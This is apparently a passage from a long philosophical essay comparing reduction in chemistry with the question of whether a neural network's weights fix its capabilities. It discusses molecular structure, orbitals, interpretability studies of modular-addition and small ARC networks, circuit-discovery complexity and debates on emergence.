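Cubane and styrene are not the best illustration of this. Franklin and Seifert suggest that the lowest-energy state of C₈H₈ is a superposition of all its isomers. *Going Quantum with Chemistry's Structures*, their short account for general readers, describes worlds splitting into some with cubane and some with styrene. But cubane has much more energy than styrene because its bonds are bent into right angles. If ε is the energy difference and t measures how strongly quantum mechanics links the two forms, cubane's share of the combined state is roughly (t/ε)² when t is much smaller than ε. If t were a millionth of ε, the share would be one in a trillion.

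A flask of cubane is therefore not in the lowest-energy state of its Hamiltonian. It contains cubane because someone synthesized it, and Franklin and Seifert agree that the cubane has a negligible chance of spontaneously turning into styrene. Mirror-image molecules are a better example because their two forms have almost exactly the same energy, so the lowest state contains equal amounts of both.

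Explaining a molecule's structure by how somebody made it also leaves unexplained why the nuclei of its ingredients were already arranged in a definite way. Franklin and Seifert allow for this, accepting that living things make sugar of only one handedness because the processes that produce it are themselves asymmetric, and that the measurement problem may arise at an earlier stage.

Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, call Franklin and Seifert's claim too optimistic. They accept that solving the measurement problem would be relevant, but deny that it would be enough to account for structure as chemists understand it. Esser's *Relational Quantum Mechanics, Causal Composition, and Molecular Structure* gives a reason for a similar doubt, which is that interactions are crucial in shaping molecules, but physicists generally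 lack detailed models of how this happens.

This criticism seems right. An interpretation of quantum mechanics may explain why a chemist finds one structure rather than a superposition of several, but it does not give the lengths of the bonds in cubane. For those, chemists still need the potential energy surface and a justification for treating the nuclei as they do. Franklin and Seifert say they leave this practical question open, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles of the two papers suggest.

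### Whether an isolated molecule has a structure

In her later paper, Seifert questions the assumption that an isolated molecule has a structure. Opponents of reduction rely on this assumption when they object that quantum mechanics does not yield that structure. Nobody has directly observed an isolated molecule's structure. Chemists usually study molecules in large numbers, and even measuring a single molecule is an interaction that ends its isolation.

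She considers two alternatives. The first is that structure might be *relational*, so that a molecule has it only when it interacts with something. She compares this to a man who is neither polite nor rude while he sits alone in a room. On this view, quantum mechanics describes an isolated system, which has no structure, while chemistry describes a molecule that has one. Not finding a structure in the isolated system would therefore not count as a failure.

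Or structure might be a disposition, like fragility, which a glass has even when nothing strikes it. The superposition would then represent the structures that a molecule could show once something interacts with it. Seifert suggests that this view would allow a weaker form of reduction, which connects one quantum description with several chemical ones.

Both views have problems. Seifert points out that some isolated molecules may acquire a definite structure through interactions between their own faster and slower motions, which would make it hard to say what the structure is relative to. The dispositional view does not explain why styrene stays styrene. If every C₈H₈ molecule were equally disposed to show every C₈H₈ structure, a bottle of styrene should sometimes turn out to contain cubane. The dispositions of real molecules must therefore depend on their quantum states, not just on which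 particles they contain.

### Orbitals and the periodic table

Chemists usually describe the electrons in an atom with *orbitals*. Each orbital is a possible state for a single electron, and at most two electrons can occupy it. A *configuration* lists the occupied orbitals. Scerri points out that configurations are not strictly compatible with quantum mechanics, because they assign particular electrons to particular orbitals even though electrons are indistinguishable. Orbitals come from an approximation that initially ignores the interactions between electrons.

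Chemists nevertheless use orbitals to explain the periodic table. Two whole numbers, n and l, label each type of orbital. According to quantum mechanics, the first four shells, numbered by n, can hold 2, 8, 18 and 32 electrons. But the rows of the table contain 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32 elements. The usual explanation for the repeated numbers is the *Madelung rule*, according to which electrons fill orbitals in order of increasing n + l. The orbital with n = 4 and l = 0 (sum 4) therefore fills before the orbital with n = 3 and l = 2 (sum 5), so a new row starts before the third shell is full.

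Scerri argues, as Hendry reports, that this order comes from chemical evidence and not from fundamental theory, and he still considers the basis of the rule an open question. Physicists can calculate the lowest-energy states of individual atoms and check the rule against the results, but Nagel's account would require deriving the rule itself.

### What calculation achieves and what it costs

The second half of Dirac's remark was too pessimistic if "soluble" includes very good approximations. For helium, a calculation that ignores the repulsion between the two electrons gives an energy of −4 hartrees, but the true value is about −2.90. Assuming that each electron partly shields the other from the nucleus gives −2.85. In 1929, the same year as Dirac's remark, the physicist Egil Hylleraas took the distance between the electrons into account and came within a tenth of a percent of the true value.

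The calculated and measured values of the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule now agree to at least eight significant figures, when the calculation includes small corrections that the Hamiltonian above leaves out. Such agreement is strong evidence that quantum mechanics is more than a loose framework for chemistry, at least for the smallest molecules.

Larger molecules are much harder. An exact treatment with a given set of orbitals has to combine every possible configuration. Suppose there are 10 electrons and 20 orbitals. Electrons have one of two *spins*, and an orbital can hold one electron of each. If five electrons have each spin, there are 15,504 ways to place the first five and 15,504 ways to place the others, which gives

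15,504² ≈ 240 million configurations.

A laptop can store that many numbers. Doubling the number of electrons and orbitals gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ configurations, roughly three billion times as many. Styrene has 56 electrons, and even the smallest standard set of orbitals for it has 48, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ configurations, far too many for any computer to list.

Chemists therefore leave out configurations that matter little, or avoid the full wavefunction. *Density functional theory*, which Hendry says they have used increasingly in recent decades, works with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, while the wavefunction of styrene's electrons depends on 168. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate formulas and often check them against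 experiments.

More accurate calculations do not always bring chemistry's concepts closer to physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes early quantum models in which the electrons of a bond stayed mostly between two atoms, as chemists had imagined. These models gave only approximately correct bond lengths and energies, and the results improved when later models let the electrons spread over the whole molecule. The philosopher Michael Weisberg concludes that bonding is real but that individual bonds may not be. If so, progress with derivability has made connectability harder, because the physics contains less for the word "bond" to refer to.

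### Properties that depend on the surroundings

Chemists often study what a substance does in the presence of other substances. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is an acid because its molecules can give up a proton. Chemists measure how readily this happens on a scale called *pKa*, where each unit lower means a tenfold stronger acid. Acetic acid has a pKa of about 4.8 in water and about 12 in dimethyl sulfoxide, another common solvent, so it is more than ten million times stronger in water, although its molecules are the same. Water molecules readily take up the proton. They also stabilise what is left of the acid by forming hydrogen bonds with it, which dimethyl sulfoxide cannot do.

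The molecule alone therefore does not fix an acid's strength. But the acid's strength in water and its strength in dimethyl sulfoxide are separate facts, and the molecule, the solvent and the laws of physics may together fix each of them.

Water also shows that a substance can have properties that its individual molecules lack. Hendry points out that pure water conducts electricity because some of its molecules split into charged fragments, which allow charge to pass along chains of molecules. (He says about one in ten million split, but a litre contains about 55 moles of water and one ten-millionth of a mole of each fragment, so the proportion is a few in a billion.) Separate, neutral water molecules could not conduct in this way.

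A reductionist can answer that water's power to conduct electricity comes from its molecules and their interactions. Hendry objects that this makes the claim true by definition, because anything water turned out to do would then count as a power of its molecules. The objection has some force against a purely verbal answer. But if physicists can start from the electrons and nuclei of many water molecules and derive how often the molecules split and how fast the charge moves, they have explained the conductivity without relying on a definition.

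Such calculations take a lot of computing power. One molecule of acetic acid has 32 electrons, and surrounding it with 100 water molecules adds 1,000 more. Chemists often replace the solvent with a uniform medium that responds to electric charge, or treat most of its molecules with classical physics. These simplified models need measured properties of the solvent as input, so the calculation no longer starts from the Schrödinger equation alone.

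## Explanation: what remains unknown when every weight is known

Anyone who has a neural network's weights, its architecture and an input can easily run the network and read off its scores, whereas nobody can solve the quantum-mechanical equations for styrene exactly. Running the network shows what it does with that input but not why, and gives little information about how it would handle the millions of inputs nobody has tried. So even if weights and architecture fix everything a network does, people may be unable to explain its behavior, or to predict it without running the network.

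### Knowing the laws and deriving the consequences

The best-known account of this gap comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that the same fundamental laws control all ordinary matter, including people's minds and bodies. But he rejects the "constructionist" idea that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He argues that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes new concepts as well as more calculation.

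His main example is superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance when cold enough. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. He also challenges readers to predict from quantum mechanics that ammonia molecules turn inside out, without first picturing the molecule as a pyramid. He thinks physicists get such pictures by inspiration and only then fit them to the laws.

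The superconductivity example also shows that the gap can close. Anderson is writing about what people manage to work out, and he never doubts that the laws determine which metals superconduct. He expects building up from the laws to be nearly impossible for very complex things, but he thinks working down from a known phenomenon to its parts can be very fruitful. People who study the insides of neural networks mostly work downward, starting with something a network can do and looking for the parts responsible.

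### A complete description that nobody understands

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes a similar gap. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures. After training, researchers have all its millions of weights and can inspect every step of its calculations, but they can explain how it tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to the weights.

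Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long looked for such rules for Go and have largely failed. Networks that recognise objects may be even harder to describe compactly, because they have to store so many unconnected facts. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so there may be no short way to write them down. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest studying how networks learn, since the code for training is short.

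This argument proves less than it seems to. Nobody can compress the numbers in a telephone directory, but everyone understands how the directory works: it lists names alphabetically, each with a number beside it. Similarly, the facts a network stores might be incompressible even if its way of finding and combining them is simple. Lillicrap and Kording do separate principles from data, but they count only the architecture and the learning process as principles. At least one trained network also contains a principle that isn't written in its training code.

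### A network that adds with angles

*Modular addition* means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a whole number p. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do modular addition and then worked out how the models did it.

The networks turn numbers into angles. For a whole number k, which sets the *frequency*, let w = 2πk/p. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa, and adding p to a number takes the angle a whole number of times around the circle, back to where it was. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, the network first looks up the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

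cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

Take p = 5 and the sum 3 + 4, whose remainder is 2. With k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The identities give

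cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, two steps of 72°. The five possible answers have the following scores, with the scores for k = 2 added.

| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
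| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency already puts the right answer first, but the second makes its lead much larger. This matters more for larger p. With p = 113 and only one frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores from a few frequencies separates the right answer clearly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies.

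Nanda and colleagues tested their account in two ways. They looked for these patterns in the weights and activations, and they ran *ablations*, which means they removed parts of the network's computation, here chosen by frequency, to see how its answers changed. If the account is right, removing the few frequencies that the network relies on should ruin its answers, while removing the others should do little harm. The ablations confirmed the algorithm, and they are the more important test because a pattern can be present in a network without contributing to its output.

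Running one of these networks on all 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113 would show how often it adds correctly. The identities explain why it adds correctly, even on pairs outside its training data. They follow from the weights, but nobody could have found them in a list of the weights without thinking of circles.

### Same task, different methods

This explanation covers those particular networks, not modular addition in general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports later findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions attention-free networks that add without using the trigonometric identities. The number of frequencies also varies. Some attention-free networks use every available frequency,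 which would be 56 for p = 113.

These networks are a real case of multiple realization. Someone who knew only that a network added perfectly couldn't tell which method it used. But how different the methods are depends on how much detail you include, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that a single abstract algorithm covers them.

Modular multiplication was harder to explain. Researchers who analysed it in the same way as addition found that the networks used all the frequencies at once, with no obvious pattern, and it looked as if multiplication worked by some less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using the wrong tool. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents, so multiplication can be turned into addition. With p = 7, for example, the remainders of the powers of 3 are:

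| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 counts as 3, and the answer is 6. This matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Only a few frequencies matter when they describe the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, and the network turns out to be doing modular addition again.

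The earlier researchers also had all the weights. What they lacked was the right concept, just as Anderson would have expected.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to ARC Prize) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 weights and each do a simple task. The collection suggests that even networks this small can be hard to explain completely. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

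| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

The handmade version of the smallest network is simple enough to follow in full. It reads two numbers one at a time and keeps two intermediate values. After it reads x₀, these are relu(x₀) and relu(−x₀). After it reads x₁, they are relu(x₁ − x₀) and relu(x₀ − x₁). It scores the first position as the first value minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second position as x₀ − x₁. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, since the second largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The same reasoning works for any two different numbers, which proves that the accuracy is 100%.

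The trained network does nearly the same thing. In some cases, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an expected error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC uses calculations of this kind to define an explanation of a network as an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without trying out examples. For a network that has to choose among ten positions, one could make a crude estimate of 10% without looking at the weights. To judge whether an estimate amounts to full understanding, ARC counts how much coincidence it leaves unexplained, in bits. For the smallest network, ARC had to check 18 yes-or-no facts about the weights, at one bit each, and two near-equalities, at about 11 bits each, for a total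 of 40 bits. Training plausibly had to put about that much into the network to make it work, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

Checking cases one by one worked because there were only a few. In deeper networks, the number of cases grows exponentially. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and thinks it "more-or-less" understands the result.

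ARC has not managed this for the network with 432 weights, but it did work out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that. After 4, 7, 2 and 9, for example, the first holds 7 and the second holds 2. Most of the other 11 units have too many connections for this kind of analysis. The handmade version uses the same idea with 22 hidden units, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to it.

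The accuracy is easy to estimate by running the network on random sequences, and 10,000 of them would usually give a result within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value. ARC says that deducing the accuracy from the weights as precisely, with the same amount of computation, would be a major research breakthrough. Seven months later, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

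ARC's standard is stricter than the everyday meaning of "explain", which doesn't usually require a percentage, but it helps catch explanations that merely sound right. The account of the five units helps explain why the network often succeeds, but it would sound just as convincing if the accuracy were 80%. A large language model can also find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of such a model would have to cover that ability too.

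### Predicting outputs without running the network

ARC has made more progress with networks that have not been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its particular weights, without running the network.

For example, suppose the input to a single ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging the unit's output over 100 random inputs gives an estimate of its mean output that is typically off by about 0.06. Calculus gives the exact mean, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

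For a whole network, Wu and colleagues start with a description of how the inputs are distributed and work out how each layer changes it. The description includes each unit's average value and how strongly the units vary together. It can also include *higher cumulants*, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

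When the required error is small enough, this method provably needs less time than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked in experiments with relu, which is not a polynomial. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare outputs, which sampling does badly because a thousand trials will usually miss something that happens once in a million.

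These results show that people can sometimes predict what a network will do from its weights with less computation than running it would take. But these networks have random weights, so they can't do anything useful, and the calculation relies on the regularities that random weights produce. Training replaces some of these regularities with other structure, and even a small amount of that structure can be difficult to understand, as the network with 432 weights shows.

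Researchers could also take a statistical approach by training thousands of small networks, measuring their accuracy, and then training another network to predict accuracy from the weights. *Model Zoos* (2022) is a dataset of populations of such networks, trained from different starting weights and with different settings. A good predictor might rely on the typical size of the weights in successful networks, in which case it would predict accuracy without explaining it.

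### The cost of finding a circuit

In a larger network, researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a small group of components that produces a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy example to show why this is harder than it sounds. The example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, and its output is the exclusive-or (⊕) of all six components.

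| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel out, so the output is always x₂. Component 1 alone gives this output, and so do components 2 and 4 together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components. The first is smaller, but neither is more clearly the one that "really" produces the output.

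The obvious way to find a small circuit is to remove components one at a time as long as the output stays the same. Here, this method removes component 6 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output, even though four of them could be removed together without changing it.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are hard. In one version, the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for a single given input. Checking every possible group of neurons is impractical, since even a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ of them. The problem is also *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.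 It stays hard for shallow networks, and many problems of this kind are also hard to solve approximately.

Some less ambitious searches are easy. For example, an algorithm can efficiently find a circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be essential, although others may be unnecessary. According to Hadad and colleagues, the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network with a million components would need around 20 checks.

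Adolfi and colleagues' theorems are about the worst case for simple layered networks. Actual networks might be easier, just as people routinely solve NP-hard scheduling problems that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is still informative, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. But those failures could also be due to poor methods. The theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't show that any particular network is beyond explanation. They also don't count against the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities, because a circuit-finding problem has a definite answer for each network, and the theorems are about how long it takes to find that answer.

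### Large language models in 2026

Researchers have had partial success in explaining how large models work internally. They can identify components that contribute to particular behaviours, and sometimes change the behaviour by altering them. In early 2026, Hadad and colleagues wrote that most methods for finding circuits were still heuristic or approximate and offered no rigorous guarantees. Their own method runs a copy of the circuit alongside the full network and uses a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a certain range. In their tests on standard vision models, circuits found the usual way, by trying sample inputs, could stop matching the full network after even a tiny change to the input.

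Nobody has a complete account of how any large language model works. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully, even in fairly simple contexts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field that studies these mechanisms "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many intriguing results but little agreement on basic concepts.

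ARC describes a debate between "ambitious" researchers, who want to understand models completely, and "pragmatic" ones. It thinks the ambitious side has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. A pragmatist could reply that partial understanding is often enough. A mechanic can find out why a car won't start without being able to derive its top speed from the blueprints. But people with only a partial understanding of a model can't work out everything it can do, so organisations such as METR have to run new models to find out.

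### Sudden jumps in ability

People often use the word "emergence" for abilities that nobody predicted. Krakauer and colleagues trace this use to Wei and others, who in 2022 defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit addition problems right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

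In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. An answer to a sum counts as wrong if even one digit is wrong. Suppose each answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. The scores above would then correspond to the following per-digit probabilities.

| Weights | Whole answers right | Each digit right |
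|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The third model is more than 13 times as large as the second, which is nearly four doublings. Accuracy on single digits rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling between the first two models and by about 13 between the last two, so it doesn't speed up. The last column, which is calculated rather than measured, shows how steady improvement can look like a jump.

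Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how far this reply applies. Even if the reply is right, the jumps still matter, because someone who needs a sum done can't use an answer with only two of its three digits correct.

The modular-addition networks have a similar history. They first memorise the training examples and much later suddenly start getting new ones right, which researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for adding with angles grows gradually while the network appears to have stopped improving. The sudden improvement comes afterwards, when training removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that these answers had been interfering with the general method. Someone who measured only accuracy on new examples would have missed all the earlier progress.

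None of this affects the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities. Small and large models have different weights, and a network's weights change during training, so the claim is consistent with any difference in ability between models or between stages of training, however sudden.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent when a system's organisation allows a new, much shorter description that still predicts what the system does. Water is one of their examples, since a few quantities such as pressure and density are enough to predict how it flows, without the position of every molecule. They think surprise and suddenness have little to do with emergence in the scientific sense. For language models, they want to reserve the term for cases in which a model succeeds at a task by using new, compressed representations inside the network.

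They add that water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so any complexity comes from their interactions, whereas each weight in a network has its own value, which training has adjusted to fit a complicated world. A compressed description of a network is therefore less likely to follow automatically, and anyone who claims emergence has to show what that description is. Lillicrap and Kording similarly argue against expecting a simple theory of the brain like the theory of gases.

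The modular-addition network seems to meet this standard. The network itself computes sums using a handful of frequencies instead of a table of thousands of memorised sums. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* reports that grokking typically comes with a drop in the network's internal complexity. Krakauer and colleagues accept that large language models may have emergent capabilities but see no proof of emergent intelligence, by which they mean using a few compressed ideas to solve a wide range of problems.

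This is a better definition than one based on surprise, because surprise depends on the observer. The network that multiplies used exponents even while researchers thought its method was unintelligible, so its compressed representation did not depend on anyone knowing about it. The definition also requires that the details determine the higher-level property. Pressure can summarise the motion of molecules only because the same motion always gives the same pressure.

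### Emergence as irreducibility

Havlík (2025) goes further in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that networks have genuine emergent properties, which come from cooperation among many simple units and can't be reduced to what the units do individually. His example is the ability to recognise cats. Because this ability is spread across the weights and no single neuron or layer has it, he regards it as an emergent property of the whole network.

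An ability can belong to a whole network and still be fully explicable from its parts. Neither hidden unit of the exclusive-or network computes exclusive-or, yet nine weights and a few lines of arithmetic completely explain how the network does it. The same is true of the modular-addition network, whose method nobody programmed. If a network's ability to recognise cats can't be explained this way, the reason must be something other than the ability being spread across the network.

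Havlík also contrasts networks with Turing machines, whose steps anyone can trace. Anyone with enough patience can trace a forward pass too, but people can't say what most of its steps are for. Tracing steps doesn't make a Turing machine's behaviour predictable in general either, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

The most striking evidence he cites is an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth affected the result of training as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict which weights training will produce, but it doesn't show that anything is left open once training has finished and the weights are known.

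Havlík himself accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic and gives the same output for the same input. When he says that nobody can derive a network's behaviour from its neurons, he often adds that the network's complexity makes this impossible in practice. On this reading, he agrees with Anderson, and the emergence he describes is weak.

In other places he describes emergent phenomena as a new order of existence with its own laws. If he means that an ability affects the network's output in some way that its neurons do not, then the proof that weights and architecture fix the scores rules this out. Hendry can argue that the laws of physics do not settle which structure a molecule has, but the arithmetic of a forward pass completely determines the network's output.

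## The comparison with chemistry: where it holds and where it fails

Anyone who compares AI with chemistry has to decide what the weights correspond to. A trained network could be like a molecule, with capabilities as its chemical properties, or like a law of nature, with prompts as the starting states it acts on. The two comparisons give different meanings to the claim that a model has a capability.

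Suppose a language model completes the prompt "The chemical symbol for tungsten is" with "W". That is correct, because the symbol comes from *wolfram*, another name for the metal.

| | Network as molecule | Network as law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | A molecule's particles and their arrangement | The rule for how any state changes |
| Prompt | What a chemist adds to the flask | The starting state |
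| The answer "W" | The product of the reaction | The next state |
| Knowing chemical symbols | A property of the molecule, like acidity | A property of some states, not of the law |

### The network as a molecule

On this view, the architecture is like the list of a molecule's particles, and the weights are like their arrangement. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights resemble isomers. The exclusive-or network and its variant that computes "or" are an example.

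*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares training with mechanics. It treats the weights as the coordinates of an object that moves with each training step. The training examples push the object towards a lower *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, until it settles in a local minimum. A molecule's nuclei settle into a valley of the potential energy surface in much the same way.

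A network is like a molecule in that it is one particular thing among many and has its abilities before anyone uses them. Acetic acid is an acid while it is in the bottle, and the model could name tungsten's symbol before anyone asked.

But a molecule that gives up a proton becomes a different molecule, whereas producing an output doesn't change a network's weights. In this respect the network is more like a catalyst, which takes part in a reaction and comes out unchanged. Molecules also react on their own when they come into contact with a suitable reactant, while a file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. If the network corresponds to a molecule, the rules of arithmetic correspond to physical law.

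### The network as a law

The other comparison comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay describes a language model as a rule that takes any text and gives probabilities for the next token. Applying the rule repeatedly extends the text, much as the laws of physics carry the world from one moment to the next. The essay calls the model a *simulator* and the characters and processes that appear in the text *simulacra*.

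When a student fails an exam, nobody attributes the student's lack of knowledge to the laws of physics, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student may pass under the same laws. janus thinks people often make this kind of mistake with language models, by treating a wrong answer to one prompt as a limit of the model. If the tungsten prompt had begun "A student who hadn't revised wrote:", the same model might well have continued with "Tu", and this would not show that it couldn't give the right symbol. janus adds that people kept finding that GPT-3 could do more than earlier tests had suggested once they tried other prompts, which is what one would expect if the model is comparable to a set of physical laws.

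The comparison is less convincing about where the knowledge is. The laws of physics don't specify what chemists call tungsten. To predict from those laws what a chemist will write, you would also need to know the state of her brain. The six-word prompt contains nothing comparable, so the model's knowledge of the symbol has to come from its weights. *Simulators* concedes that in a language model, unlike in the exam, knowledge does not belong purely to the states.

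Jan K and other members of a seminar on this theory developed the comparison further under the name "semiotic physics". They explain the difference by noting that a prompt consists of signs. Describing what a sign refers to usually takes far more information than the sign contains, and most of that information must come from inside the model. Schrödinger's equation needs no such store of knowledge because it applies directly to the physical world rather than to words about it.

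They also ask whether a perfect predictor of text would end up using Schrödinger's equation, since physical processes produced all the text it learned from. Even if a model could calculate with the equation, its input would be text, not a quantum state. It would have to consider every quantum state of the world that could have led to that text, calculate how each develops, and average the results. That would take far too much computation, so they expect models to use shortcuts, and a model's "laws" to differ from those of physics.

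The law comparison works best for base models. janus describes models trained only to predict text and contrasts them with models trained with reinforcement learning. Most chatbots since then have had both kinds of training. Their weights still define a rule for continuing any text, but developers have adjusted that rule to favour one character, the helpful assistant.

### Two ways to divide one function

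The scores are F(θ, x), where F is the architecture, θ the weights and x the input. The two comparisons divide this function differently into a law and the state it acts on, but the scores are the same under both. In the molecule comparison, the law is F, the arithmetic recipe, and the state is θ and x together. In the law comparison, the law is F with the weights filled in, and the state is x alone.

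Neither division matches physics well, because θ is fixed like a law but full of detail like a state. The closest counterpart in chemistry may be a molecule's Hamiltonian, which stays the same while the molecule's state changes and determines how those changes happen. But the Hamiltonian contains very little information, since a list of the molecule's particles is enough to write it down, and isomers such as cubane and styrene share the same one.

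The molecule comparison better suits the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities, because it attributes capabilities to the network. If capabilities belong only to texts, asking whether a model can do chemistry is like asking whether physics can. Physics can, in the sense that it allows chemists to exist, but it equally allows every other possible skill. Allowing any prompt or harness had the same effect, since it made every universal model capable of everything a computer can do.

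### Where the comparison holds

In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in a laboratory. Many scientists at the time believed that living things depended on something beyond ordinary matter, and textbooks describe his result as a landmark in the decline of that belief, though some historians think it played a fairly small part. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, uses the story to argue that intelligence also consists of ordinary parts. Our ignorance of how a brain or a language model works would then be a fact about us, like not knowing how a hidden coin has landed.

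Wöhler's urea had the same properties as urea from a kidney, because those properties depend on the molecules and not on where they came from. Similarly, two networks with the same weights have the same core function however they were trained. Wöhler's result makes it more plausible that capabilities depend on physical facts of some kind, but these could include facts about the harness and the computer, so the result gives no reason to think that only the weights matter.

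In both fields, a complete description may also be hard to understand. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry* (2021), a network's mathematical operations explain it completely but hardly help a human reader understand it. The paper compares this with calculating a reaction's energy from quantum mechanics. To make sense of the result, a chemist may look only at the *frontier orbitals*, the highest-energy orbitals that contain electrons and the lowest-energy empty ones. This is useful because it leaves out most of the calculation, but that also makes it an incomplete explanation.

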